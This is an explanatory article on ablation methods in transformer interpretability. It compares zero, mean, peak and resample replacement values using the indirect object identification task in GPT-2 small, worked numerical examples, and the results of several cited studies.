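# Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation: what to put in place of a removed network component

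## What it means to remove a component

Ablation measures what a part of a neural network contributes. Researchers disable the part, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The method is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Researchers in the field use it to rank the parts of a model by importance and to find the small group of parts that performs a given task. Disabling a part means replacing its output with other numbers, because the computation that follows still needs an input there. The experimenter has to choose those numbers, and the result depends on the choice.

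### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. It first turns each token into a vector that encodes the token's identity and position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position that every later part of the network adds to.

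The network then works through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream in two steps. The attention heads go first. A head looks back over the sequence, gives each position a weight, and brings a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The second step belongs to the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons that processes each position on its own. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer *i* is

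stream(i) = stream(i − 1) + the sum of the layer's head outputs + the MLP output.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these logits into probabilities.

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablated these one at a time. A component can also be smaller, such as a single neuron or the vector for one token, or larger, such as a whole layer. A component's activation is the value it produces on a given input.

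### Something has to go in the gap

Suppose a researcher wants to switch off one attention head in GPT-2 small. Every later part takes the residual stream as its input, and the stream is a vector of 768 numbers whether or not the head works. Leaving the head out of the sum that forms the stream is the same as adding a vector of zeros, which is only one of the values the researcher could choose. As Oskin (2026) observes in *Through the Looking Glass*, a transformer has no null value for a component's output.

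Replacing a component's output with zero can do more than remove information, because later layers need not treat zero as the absence of a signal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. A head that adds nearly the same vector for every text carries little information about any particular sentence, but removing that vector can still disrupt the layers that learned to work with it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places the usual replacements on a single scale, which runs from the component's normal activation on a prompt, at +1, to its activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, at −1. The data, rather than the experimenter, determine where zero and the average fall on this scale.

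In the standard notation, M(x) is the output of model M on input x, and A(x) is the activation of component A on that input. M_A(x, a) is the output of M on x with A set to a chosen value a. To compute it, one runs the network normally up to A, replaces A(x) with a, and computes the rest of the network from there. Setting a equal to A(x) gives the original output, and any other value is an intervention.

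### The usual test case

Researchers have made most of their comparisons between replacement values on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John". A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

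In their account of how the model does this, some heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads near the end of the network copy the remaining name to the output.

The replacement values come from a second set of sentences, the ABC prompts, which fill the same templates with three different names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no right answer, but the sentence is still grammatical and the next word should still be a name. An activation from an ABC prompt therefore keeps what the two sets of sentences have in common but lacks the information that decides between Mary and John.

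Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied in any language model, and researchers still use the task, mostly for practical reasons. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, uses it to compare four replacement rules. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) mentions that the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and that the templates vary in controlled ways. The drawback is that GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, so it is unclear how much of what holds for this model and task holds elsewhere. Even in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names.

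### Measuring the damage

Li and Janson define the ablation loss gap, written Δ, as the performance of the ablated model minus that of the full one, where performance means expected loss and a higher figure is worse. They measure both against the full model's own predictions. The full model matches itself perfectly, so its term vanishes and

Δ = the average, over inputs X from the task, of L(M_A(X, a), M(X)).

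The loss L is usually the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the ablated model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. Li and Janson prefer to score the ablated model against the full model's predictions rather than the correct answers, partly because the predictions are more efficient to learn from, since they give a probability for every possible next token while a text contains only one. No ablated model can score better than the original under this loss, which is appropriate because the aim is to explain the model, not to improve it.

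Many IOI experiments instead use the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 for the intact GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The logit difference and the KL divergence can disagree. On average the model gives the right name a probability of only 49 percent, and the logit difference does not measure what an ablation does to tokens other than the two names. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that push against the right name, and the logit difference rose when they replaced either head's direct contribution to the output. Under the KL divergence, such a rise is a departure from the intact model, like any other change.

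### Components, connections and circuits

Replacing a component's activation changes the input of every later component that reads from it. To test its effect on only one of them, one can ablate the connection between the two. For example, Wang and colleagues found that head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) is one of four S-inhibition heads that influence which positions the name mover heads attend to. The residual stream is a sum, so to test only 8.6's influence on name mover 9.9, one can subtract 8.6's contution from the input to 9.9, add a replacement, and leave the original in place for every other component. If components are the nodes of a graph and connections are its edges, ablating a node is equivalent to replacing its output with the same value on all its outgoing edges. One can also ablate individual paths from input to output, which is more specific than ablating edges,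 but Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical.

Experimenters must also choose which components to remove. Ablating one or a few tests whether the model needs them. Ablating everything except a chosen set tests whether that set is enough. Researchers call the set a circuit when they claim that it carries out the task, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference when they ablated the other heads and left the MLP blocks alone. Because this kind of experiment replaces many activations at once, its results depend much more on the replacement value than the results of removing a few components do, as Oskin found.

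Both experiments can also be run in reverse. The researcher runs the model on an ABC prompt and writes in activations from the original sentence to see whether this restores the answer. Miller and colleagues caution that the reversed experiment is not an equivalent test of a circuit, because when the restored activations are those of the circuit's own components, their signal can also travel along connections outside the circuit.

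A component can contribute to the intact model's output even if ablating it produces a small Δ. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, they expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup heads switch on after ablation. They argue that components that seem to compensate were already opposing the signal in the intact model, and that ablation reduces this opposition. Of the ten heads they tested in the IOI circuit, seven had an effect that changed in proportion to the signal removed, and all seven opposed that signal. Under either explanation, Δ measures what the rest of the network does without the component, which may differ from what the component did in the intact model.

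### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on the task, at best, without the component. They take "without" to mean that the replacement value carries no information about the current input. Formally, it is a random quantity statistically independent of the input X. An ablation that meets this condition is called total. Any constant qualifies, whether zero, an average or a value found by training, and so does the component's activation on another input drawn at random.

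In a partial ablation, the replacement may still depend on the input. Adding random noise to an activation is partial because the result still depends on the original activation. Using the activation from a paired sentence that differs only in the names is also partial, because the two sentences have the same length, name positions and other wording. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over ABC prompts with the same template as the current prompt. Their ablation is partial by this definition because the average depends on the template. Someone studying how the model picks the name may prefer this, since it leaves the grammar in place.

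An ablation is total only with respect to the component it replaces. The other components have still processed the real input, and they often hold much the same information. Li and Janson remark that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from its neighbours in the same layer. The information from the other components may therefore contradict the replacement.

### Deletion and spoofing

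Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss from removing information the network would have used. Spoofing is the loss from false information in the replacement value, and it takes two forms. In the first, the replacement makes the network process the input as if it were a different input. If a name mover's activation is replaced with one from a sentence about Ash and Serena, the network may answer "Serena". In the second, the replacement conflicts with information from the remaining components, and the network processes the input in a way it never processed any input in training. For example, the replacement value for an S-inhibition head might mark the first name as the repeated one while other heads mark the second. The later layers were never trained on that combination, so their output may be poor for reasons unrelated to what the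 head normally contributes.

Only deletion is relevant to how much the component matters. Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any difference in Δ between two total ablations of the same component to spoofing.

Li and Janson illustrate the first form with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′, and it relies entirely on component A to distinguish them. If the information in A is missing, the sensible output is (0.5, 0.5). The KL divergence from (1, 0) is then 1 · log(1/0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69. (Li and Janson print log 0.5, which has the wrong sign.) If A(x′) is inserted while the classifier is running on x, the classifier outputs (0, 1). This gives the right label a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. A(x′) is an ordinary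 activation and nothing else in the network conflicts with it, but it belongs to the wrong input.

Real models do not output exact zeros, but the gap remains in less extreme cases. If the classifier assigns 99 percent probability to the right label on each input, an even split gives a loss of about 0.64 and the swapped activation gives a loss of about 4.5. Drawing the replacement at random from the two inputs gives the right activation half the time, but the average loss is still about 2.25, more than three times the loss from the missing information.

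Replacing A with a constant does not always avoid the problem. Suppose that A is a single number, 1 on x and 3 on x′, and that the later layers assign probability 1 to the first label when A is below 2, probability 1 to the second when A is above 2, and equal probability to both when A is 2. Setting A to 2 gives a loss of log 2. Setting A to 0 gives the first label probability 1 on every input, so the loss on x′ is infinite.

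## Zero ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with a vector of zeros, so the ablated model computes M_A(x, 0). It needs no reference data or training and uses the same value for every task. Zeroing an attention head means setting its output to zero at each token position and running the rest of the network on the changed residual stream.

### Where the zeros go

A head computes its output in stages, and the zeros can go in at more than one of them. In GPT-2 small, a head first mixes 64-number "value" vectors from the positions it attends to. An output matrix W_O then turns the 64 numbers into the 768 of the stream, and an output bias b_O, which is the same for every input, joins the result:

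head output = (attention weights × values) · W_O + b_O.

Zeroing the finished output also removes the bias, while zeroing the 64-number mixture leaves the bias in the stream. Li and Janson replace the mixture, which is sensible for a single head because the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small share one output bias. Meta's open Llama 3 models have no biases there, so the two versions are equivalent. The difference is easier to overlook for an MLP block, because a paper could describe either version as zeroing the MLP. Zeroing all the neurons leaves the block's output bias in place, while zeroing the output removes it.

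Some researchers intervene earlier in the computation, on the attention weights. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) ablates heads in Llama-3.1-8B by setting these weights to zero, which makes the mixture of value vectors a vector of zeros, as before. Attention knockout instead stops a head from attending to chosen positions. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, blocked those positions before the softmax that makes the weights sum to one, so the remaining positions take up the freed weight and the head still outputs a mixture of values.

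Whether to zero the first token position is a separate decision. Li and Janson start every prompt with the same padding token, and since no position can draw on later ones, each component's activation at that token is the same for every prompt. They leave this activation alone and write zeros only from the next position on, because heads may read from the first position when no token in the sequence gives a strong signal. This makes the position more a structural part of the architecture than a source of information about the input. Zeros there could disturb many later heads without removing anything that distinguishes one prompt from another. However, the activation at every other position also has a part that is the same for every prompt, and zero ablation removes it.

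### The constant part and the varying part

Any activation can be split into its average over a set of inputs and its deviation from that average:

A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average of A(X) and δ(X) averages to zero.

Only δ(x) varies across inputs in the set. Setting A to zero removes both μ and δ(x), whereas setting A to μ removes only δ(x).

Suppose a head outputs (5, 1) on half the prompts and (5, −1) on the other half. Then μ is (5, 0) and δ(x) is (0, 1) or (0, −1). All the information is in the sign of the second number. Zeroing the head moves its output by √26, or about 5.1, while removing only δ(x) would move it by 1.

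The constant matters if later layers depend on it. Suppose a neuron in the next MLP block computes max(0, 5 − a), where a is the first number. In the intact network a is always 5, so the neuron outputs 0. When the head is zeroed, a is 0 and the neuron outputs 5 on every prompt, so all the layers after it receive a signal they never received in training. This happens even though the neuron has nothing to do with the information the head carried. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that ablations are harder to interpret in networks with MLP blocks partly because removing a head might shift the effective bias of some neurons and "break" them, even though the head had no meaningful role.

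The amount of damage also depends on how the network's weights are written. Suppose we subtract (5, 0) from the head's output and add it to the layer's output bias. The stream and the model's predictions would be the same as before on every prompt. But the head would now output (0, 1) or (0, −1), and zeroing it would leave the neuron inactive. The two networks would therefore give different values of Δ for the same head, even though they compute the same function. Replacing the head's output with its average would give the same result in both, because the stream receives (5, 0) either way. Miller and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, object that the zero point is arbitrary, and this example is one way to make that objection precise.

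### The effect on normalisation

Zeroing a component can also change the apparent size of the components left in place. Every head and MLP block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the network normalises the stream once more before it computes the logits. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Li and Janson simplify this to division by the vector's length, which is enough to show the effect.

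If a head supplies the 3 in a stream of (3, 4) and other components supply the 4, the stream has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the head leaves (0, 4), which has length 4 and normalises to (0, 1). The second number rises by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, although the ablation did not touch the components that produced it. If the 4 favoured the right answer, the ablation will seem to have strengthened support for that answer. Zeroing a head that partly cancels what is already in the stream has the opposite effect, because the stream becomes longer and everything else is smaller after normalisation.

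Normalisation can also hide the effect of zeroing a head. Suppose two heads do the same job and each adds 3 to the stream's first number, while other components add 2 to the second. The stream (6, 2) has length 6.3, so its first number is 0.95 after normalisation. With one head zeroed, the stream is (3, 2) and the normalised first number is 0.83. The heads' combined contribution has halved, but the value the next layer receives has dropped by only 12 percent. Olsson and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation of their own results, since ablating similar heads one at a time may understate the importance of both if the final normalisation rescales the stream.

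*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect in real models. Self-repair occurs when the rest of a network makes up for part of an ablated head's contribution. One of the paper's examples is a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Attention heads and the MLP block run in parallel within each layer of this model, so no component reads that head's output, and only the final normalisation can compensate for its removal. The output still showed self-repair when the head was ablated. The paper reports that a ratio of only 1.02 in the scaling factor is enough to produce some self-repair.

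The experiments found the problem with both mean ablation and zero ablation. Zero ablation makes it worse when a component's output has a large constant part. If the head in the first example supplied a 3 on every input, mean ablation would leave the stream unchanged at (3, 4).

### When zero does mean "off"

Some components often output zero in normal operation. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), so its output is zero whenever its total input z is negative. Many ReLU neurons are inactive on most inputs, as are the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. If a neuron outputs 0 on 95 percent of inputs and 2 on the rest, its mean is 0.1. Mean ablation would therefore give later layers a value the neuron never outputs, while zero ablation would give them the value they receive from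 it on most inputs.

Even so, a zero still carries some information here. If the neuron responds to French text, a zero activation indicates that the text is not French. Zeroing the neuron on a French sentence therefore gives the later layers false evidence, which is Li and Janson's first form of spoofing. On the 95 percent of inputs where the neuron was already at zero, zeroing changes nothing.

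Attention heads have no comparable resting value. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it must output a mixture of value vectors even when no token is relevant. In that case it can produce a roughly constant output by attending to the first token, as described above, but there is no reason for that constant to be zero.

A network can also learn to treat zero as "off" through dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step so that the network learns to predict without them. Li and Janson accept that training with dropout would solve the spoofing problem. If later layers have learned that a zero from component A means A carries no information, then Δ under zero ablation accurately measures deletion.

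Li and Janson object to retraining the network with dropout for two reasons. Retraining produces a different model, when the aim was to explain the original one. Dropout also rewards the network for performing well when any component is missing, so the network should learn to spread the same computation over many components. Each component will then look dispensable, which makes it difficult to tell where the network performs a given computation. They conclude that ablation measurements on the retrained model may be more accurate but less useful for interpretability.

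Dropout can make zero a trained-in off value for heads only if it drops whole heads. Standard dropout drops individual numbers independently. At a rate of 10 percent, the probability of dropping all 64 numbers in a head's mixture together is 10^−64, so this effectively never happens. A network trained this way has often run with parts of a head's output missing, but never with the whole head missing.

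### Reading predictions from an intermediate layer

Zero ablation also occurs under another name. To see what a transformer would predict halfway through its computation, researchers often take the residual stream after some layer i and apply the unembedding to it, the matrix that normally turns the final stream into logits. With N layers, the final stream is

stream(N) = stream(i) + the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks in layers i + 1 to N.

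If every layer after i outputs zero, stream(N) equals stream(i). Li and Janson point out that reading a prediction from layer i at the last token is therefore equivalent to zeroing every later layer. In GPT-2 small, reading a prediction with six layers remaining means zeroing 72 attention heads and six MLP blocks at once.

This makes a bad intermediate prediction hard to interpret. The stream may lack the information needed for the answer, or it may have it but lack the constants that later layers normally add before the unembedding. Li and Janson note that activations at different layers can differ in meaning. An alternative, the tuned lens, is a trained linear map with a bias that translates the stream at layer i into a final-layer stream. The bias can supply some of the missing constants.

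### From pruning heads to testing circuits

Researchers commonly used zeros to remove parts of a model's input before the practice became common for components. Li and Janson cite studies from 2017 onwards in which researchers blanked out pixels or words to see which ones a model relied on.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed attention heads by multiplying each head's output by a mask that was 1 in normal operation and 0 to switch the head off. Their main model translated English into French, and its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers of 16 heads. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. When they zeroed the 96 encoder heads one at a time, only eight of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it.

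To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the loss was to each mask:

I_h = the average, over inputs x, of |Att_h(x) · ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|,

where Att_h(x) is the output of head h and L is the loss. This is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the mask went from 1 to 0. It contains the whole activation, so a head can score highly because of its constant part alone. Pruning in this order removed about 20 percent of the heads from the translation model and 40 percent from BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

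Olsson and colleagues used ablation to find out what particular heads do, whereas Michel and colleagues wanted to know how many heads a model needs. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability that the same token will come next. They suspected that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th.

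Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at various stages of training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all on the smaller models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Zeroing is easiest to defend in these models because, if the attention patterns are held fixed, the logits are a sum of terms from the different heads, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation. Zeroing a head then subtracts exactly the terms that contain it. The sum breaks down in models with MLP blocks, and Olsson and colleagues regarded the ablations there as only suggestive of the same conclusion about induction heads.

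Researchers still regularly use zero ablation. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that zeroing one induction head in Llama-3.1-8B had minimal effect on prompts that contained a pattern, but zeroing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the pattern. It also reports that ablating these heads easily breaks the model. Zero ablation alone makes it hard to tell how much of this damage comes from losing the heads' information about patterns and how much comes from losing the constant part of their output.

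Researchers often zero other heads as a control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed heads whose activations could be used to decode a sequence's hidden context with a score above 85 percent. Zeroing the same number of heads chosen at random from those scoring 55 percent or less had much smaller effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed whole circuits in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their random control had the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, and they counted only the accuracy lost from ablating the circuit beyond that lost from ablating the control.

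Such a control accounts for the general damage from zeroing that many components, but not for differences in μ. If the heads under study have larger constant parts than the random ones, zeroing them will do more damage even if they carry no more information. Repeating the experiment with averages in place of zeros is a more direct check. Li and Subramani did this and report that their conclusions held.

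### The case for zero

Zero ablation is the right experiment for someone who intends to delete the component. A head whose weights have been removed contributes nothing, constant part included. Michel and colleagues had this use in mind: when they actually removed half of BERT's heads instead of masking them, the model ran up to 17.5 percent faster. (Some pruning methods leave a trained constant behind in place of the removed block, but that is an addition to the network.)

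μ can also matter when nobody plans to delete anything, because whether something counts as constant depends on the set of inputs. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every IOI prompt, and this vector makes the model expect a name. Replacing the head's output with its IOI average would show no effect, because the vector is part of μ for those prompts. But relative to ordinary text, the vector is information that the model needs to complete the sentence. Miller and colleagues consider it an advantage that mean and resample ablation preserve what is constant across the task, such as generic grammar processing, because this isolates the task itself. Zero ablation removes these constants too, which suits a researcher who wants to measure everything the head contributes. However, it also removes any offset that carries no information relative to either set of inputs, and a single zero ablation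 cannot separate the two effects.

A small effect under zeroing is therefore easier to interpret than a large one. Zeroing removes all of a component's information and may do further damage. If the model still performs almost as well, it probably did not need that information, unless other components or the normalisation made up for the loss. So most objections to zero as a baseline do not undermine the finding that most of the 96 encoder heads are individually dispensable. By contrast, when Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the last layer that passes information from the encoder to the rest of the translation model, the score fell by 13.56 points. The other 15 heads may have carried essential information about the source sentence, but removing their 15 constant vectors at once may also have contributed to the drop.

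## Mean ablation and other fixed typical values

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This average is the constant part μ described above, so the ablation removes only what varies from one input to the next. The ablated model computes

M_A(x, μ), where μ = the average of A(X′) over inputs X′ from a reference set.

To estimate μ, the researcher chooses n reference inputs, runs the intact model on each, records the activations and averages them:

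μ ≈ (A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(xₙ)) / n.

The researcher stores the average and inserts it whenever the model runs on a test prompt. The padding token that Li and Janson put before every prompt needs no special rule, because the average at that position equals the normal value.

Two researchers can mean-ablate the same head but insert different vectors, because they averaged over different inputs, treated token positions differently or used different numbers of samples.

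### Which inputs to average over

The average keeps any information that is the same across all the reference inputs, so the choice of inputs determines which information the ablation removes. Researchers have used general text, prompts from the task, and counterfactual prompts.

The broadest choice is to average over the model's training data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average over the pretraining data. Because that code varies so much, the average contains little information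 beyond the unit's usual level, and the circuit has to supply the rest, including facts that are true of every prompt in the task.

Li and Janson instead average over prompts from the task itself. On IOI, this average keeps the information that the next word should be a name and that one name occurs twice, but loses the names themselves.

Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts rather than IOI prompts because a name repeats in every IOI prompt, so the average output of the heads that detect repeated names would still contain their signal. An average over ABC prompts removes the repetition signal but keeps, for example, the fact that a head is outputting a name. Li and Janson call this counterfactual mean ablation and write the replacement as the average of A(π(X′)), where π turns a task prompt into a counterfactual one. When they ablated the components of GPT-2 small one at a time,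 the choice of prompts made little difference, with Δ averaging 0.0405 for task means and 0.0412 for counterfactual means.

The reference set matters most when its prompts share an answer. For example, if all the prompts have the answer "Paris", as "The Louvre is in the city of" does, a head might add the same "Paris" vector on each of them. The head's average output is then that vector, so mean ablation changes nothing and Δ is zero, even if the model gets the answer entirely from this head. If only 80 percent of the prompts have the answer "Paris", the average still contains 80 percent of the vector, and the ablated model will tend to answer "Paris".

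Reference prompts can also share an answer in a less obvious way. If the first name is repeated in every reference prompt for IOI, the average output of an S-inhibition head will steer attention away from the first name, which is enough to solve any test prompt with the same order of names. A reference set in which the first and second names are repeated equally often avoids this, because the two signals largely cancel in the average.

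### Token positions and sample size

A component produces an activation at every token, so the researcher also has to decide how to treat different positions. One option is to take a single average over all of them, but early positions can distort it. Li and Janson used a pooled average as a starting point for optimal ablation and left out everything up to the ninth token because the embeddings of early positions may have idiosyncratic effects.

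The alternative is a separate average for each position, which works best when a position has the same role in every prompt. IOI prompts come from 15 templates, which can have different kinds of words at the same position. The fourth token is a name in "When Mary and John went to the store", but it is "and" in "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". An average over both would mix a head's output at a name with its output at a conjunction, so Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. The disadvantages are that the ablation is partial and that each average uses only the prompts from one template.

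A small sample can leave part of the original activation in place. If the test prompt x is one of the n reference prompts, then

μ = (1/n) · A(x) + (1 − 1/n) · (the average over the other n − 1 prompts).

Li and Janson used 20,000 samples, which makes the first term negligible. With ten samples, a tenth of the original activation would remain, and with one sample the ablation would leave the activation unchanged.

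On IOI they ran into this problem despite the large sample. The prompts differ in length, so fewer of them reach the later positions. If a single prompt is the longest, the average at its last position is that prompt's own activation. The replacement then carries information that identifies the prompt, which a total ablation must not do. (Their other task, completing sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, has prompts of equal length and avoids the problem.)

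Li and Janson's remedy depends on m, the length of the shortest prompt. Each position before m keeps its own average. They pool the activations from position m onwards into one average and insert it at each of those positions. With three prompts of 12, 14 and 17 tokens, m is 12, and the pooled average contains one activation from the shortest prompt, three from the middle one and six from the longest.

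Pooling has a drawback at the last token, where the model gives its answer. In this example, only three of the ten pooled activations come from a last token, so the value inserted there mostly reflects what the component does at earlier tokens. Taking a separate average at each position, counted back from the end of the prompt, solves this. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses this method to study how Llama 3 models do arithmetic in equations, word problems and Python code, which differ considerably in length. Every prompt then contributes to the average at the final token, and the small samples fall at the start of the longest prompts instead. The averages come from arithmetic problems that are not used for evaluation, so no test prompt contributes to its own replacement values.

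The size of the reference set also affects how faithful the IOI circuit appears to be.

### When the average is not a typical value

The average of a component's outputs may not resemble any of them. If a head outputs (1, 0) on half of the prompts and (0, 1) on the other half, its average is (0.5, 0.5), a vector the head never produces. The average is also shorter than the real outputs, with a length of about 0.71 instead of 1.

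This shortening is general. With δ(x) as the deviation from the average,

|μ|² = the average of |A(X)|² − the average of |δ(X)|².

In the example, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The more an output varies relative to its size, the shorter its average is. If a head had k equally common outputs, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, their average would have length 1/√k. If the head copied one of 100 names in this way, the average would be a tenth as long as a normal output.

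The effect of mean ablation depends on how later layers use the output. If they add it to the scores for the two names, (0.5, 0.5) gives each name half of the usual increase, which is reasonable without information about which name is correct. When everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is the best constant. But if two later neurons each respond to one of the numbers only when it is above 0.8, exactly one of them is active in the intact network and neither is active after mean ablation. With a threshold of 0.4, both would be active after mean ablation, which also never happens in the intact network.

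### Peak ablation

One way to avoid an untypical average is to insert the most common value instead. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed this as peak ablation. The paper uses the term "attention neuron" for each individual number in a head's mixture of value vectors. For each neuron, peak ablation sorts the activations over a dataset into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement.

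They reasoned that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and moves away from this value when it responds to something. Replacing the activation with a constant far from the default would then add noise to the residual stream as well as remove information. Most of the neurons they plotted had activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero were nearly the same. A minority did not, including one with two peaks, neither at zero.

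They compared the replacements in four models. OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B predict the next token of a text, RoBERTa Large restores hidden or altered tokens, and ViT Base classifies images. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10 percent until none were left, and repeated this with three random seeds. They tested the language models on 100,000 tokens of text and ViT on 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage of correct top predictions with 50 and 90 percent of the neurons ablated.

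| Replacement | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 / 12.8 | 51.3 / 11.7 | 52.6 / 6.4 | 47.7 / 0.2 |
| Mean | 42.4 / 12.6 | 49.7 / 10.8 | 51.1 / 10.5 | 48.7 / 0.2 |
| Zero | 41.8 / 11.1 | 48.0 / 9.5 | 48.7 / 11.2 | 48.7 / 0.5 |
| Resampling (best variant) | 29.9 / 7.4 | 27.0 / 7.4 | 24.8 / 7.6 | 39.3 / 0.4 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in OPT and Mistral, but its lead over the mean was small. The lead at 50 percent was about two points in each model, and the mean's result in OPT varied by 1.8 points. In ViT the differences between the three constants were not statistically significant, and almost all of the loss depended on which neurons the researchers removed. In RoBERTa the peak led at 50 percent, but at 90 percent it did worse than both the mean and zero. Resampling with random tokens gave the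 lowest cross-entropy loss at 90 percent, 11.3, compared with 13.0 for zero, 13.3 for the mean and 13.5 for the peak.

The poor results for resampling elsewhere are weak evidence about resample ablation as circuit researchers use it. They normally take the replacement activations from other prompts in the same task, whereas Pochinkov and colleagues took them from random characters, random tokens, text generated by OPT or, for ViT, random pixels.

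Peak ablation can also produce a combination of values that never occurs, because it treats each neuron separately. If a head outputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally often, each number is 0 two thirds of the time, so peak ablation replaces the output with (0, 0, 0). The head never outputs that vector, and it never outputs the mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), either.

### Objections to the mean, and a reply

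The best-known criticism of mean ablation comes from the researchers who developed causal scrubbing, a strict test of explanations of a model's behaviour. The test replaces activations with real ones from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Gao and colleagues summarise the developers' three objections to mean ablation and answer each.

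Mean ablation may take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way, as the average (0.5, 0.5) does in the example above. Gao and colleagues answer that this matters only if the circuit depends on the units outside it. Even then, they expect abnormal activations to harm performance much more often than they help it.

The developers also object that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. Gao and colleagues accept that it probably makes the measurements more variable and makes the circuits look worse on average, but they think it is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

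Both replies depend on the errors usually making the circuit look worse. This is more plausible when the mean is taken over general code than over task prompts, because a mean over task prompts can contain the answer. But Gao and colleagues choose the circuit by training a mask to find units that give a low task loss under mean ablation, and this search will favour any cases in which an abnormal value happens to help. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits to improve its predictions before scoring it, a step they are not sure is principled.

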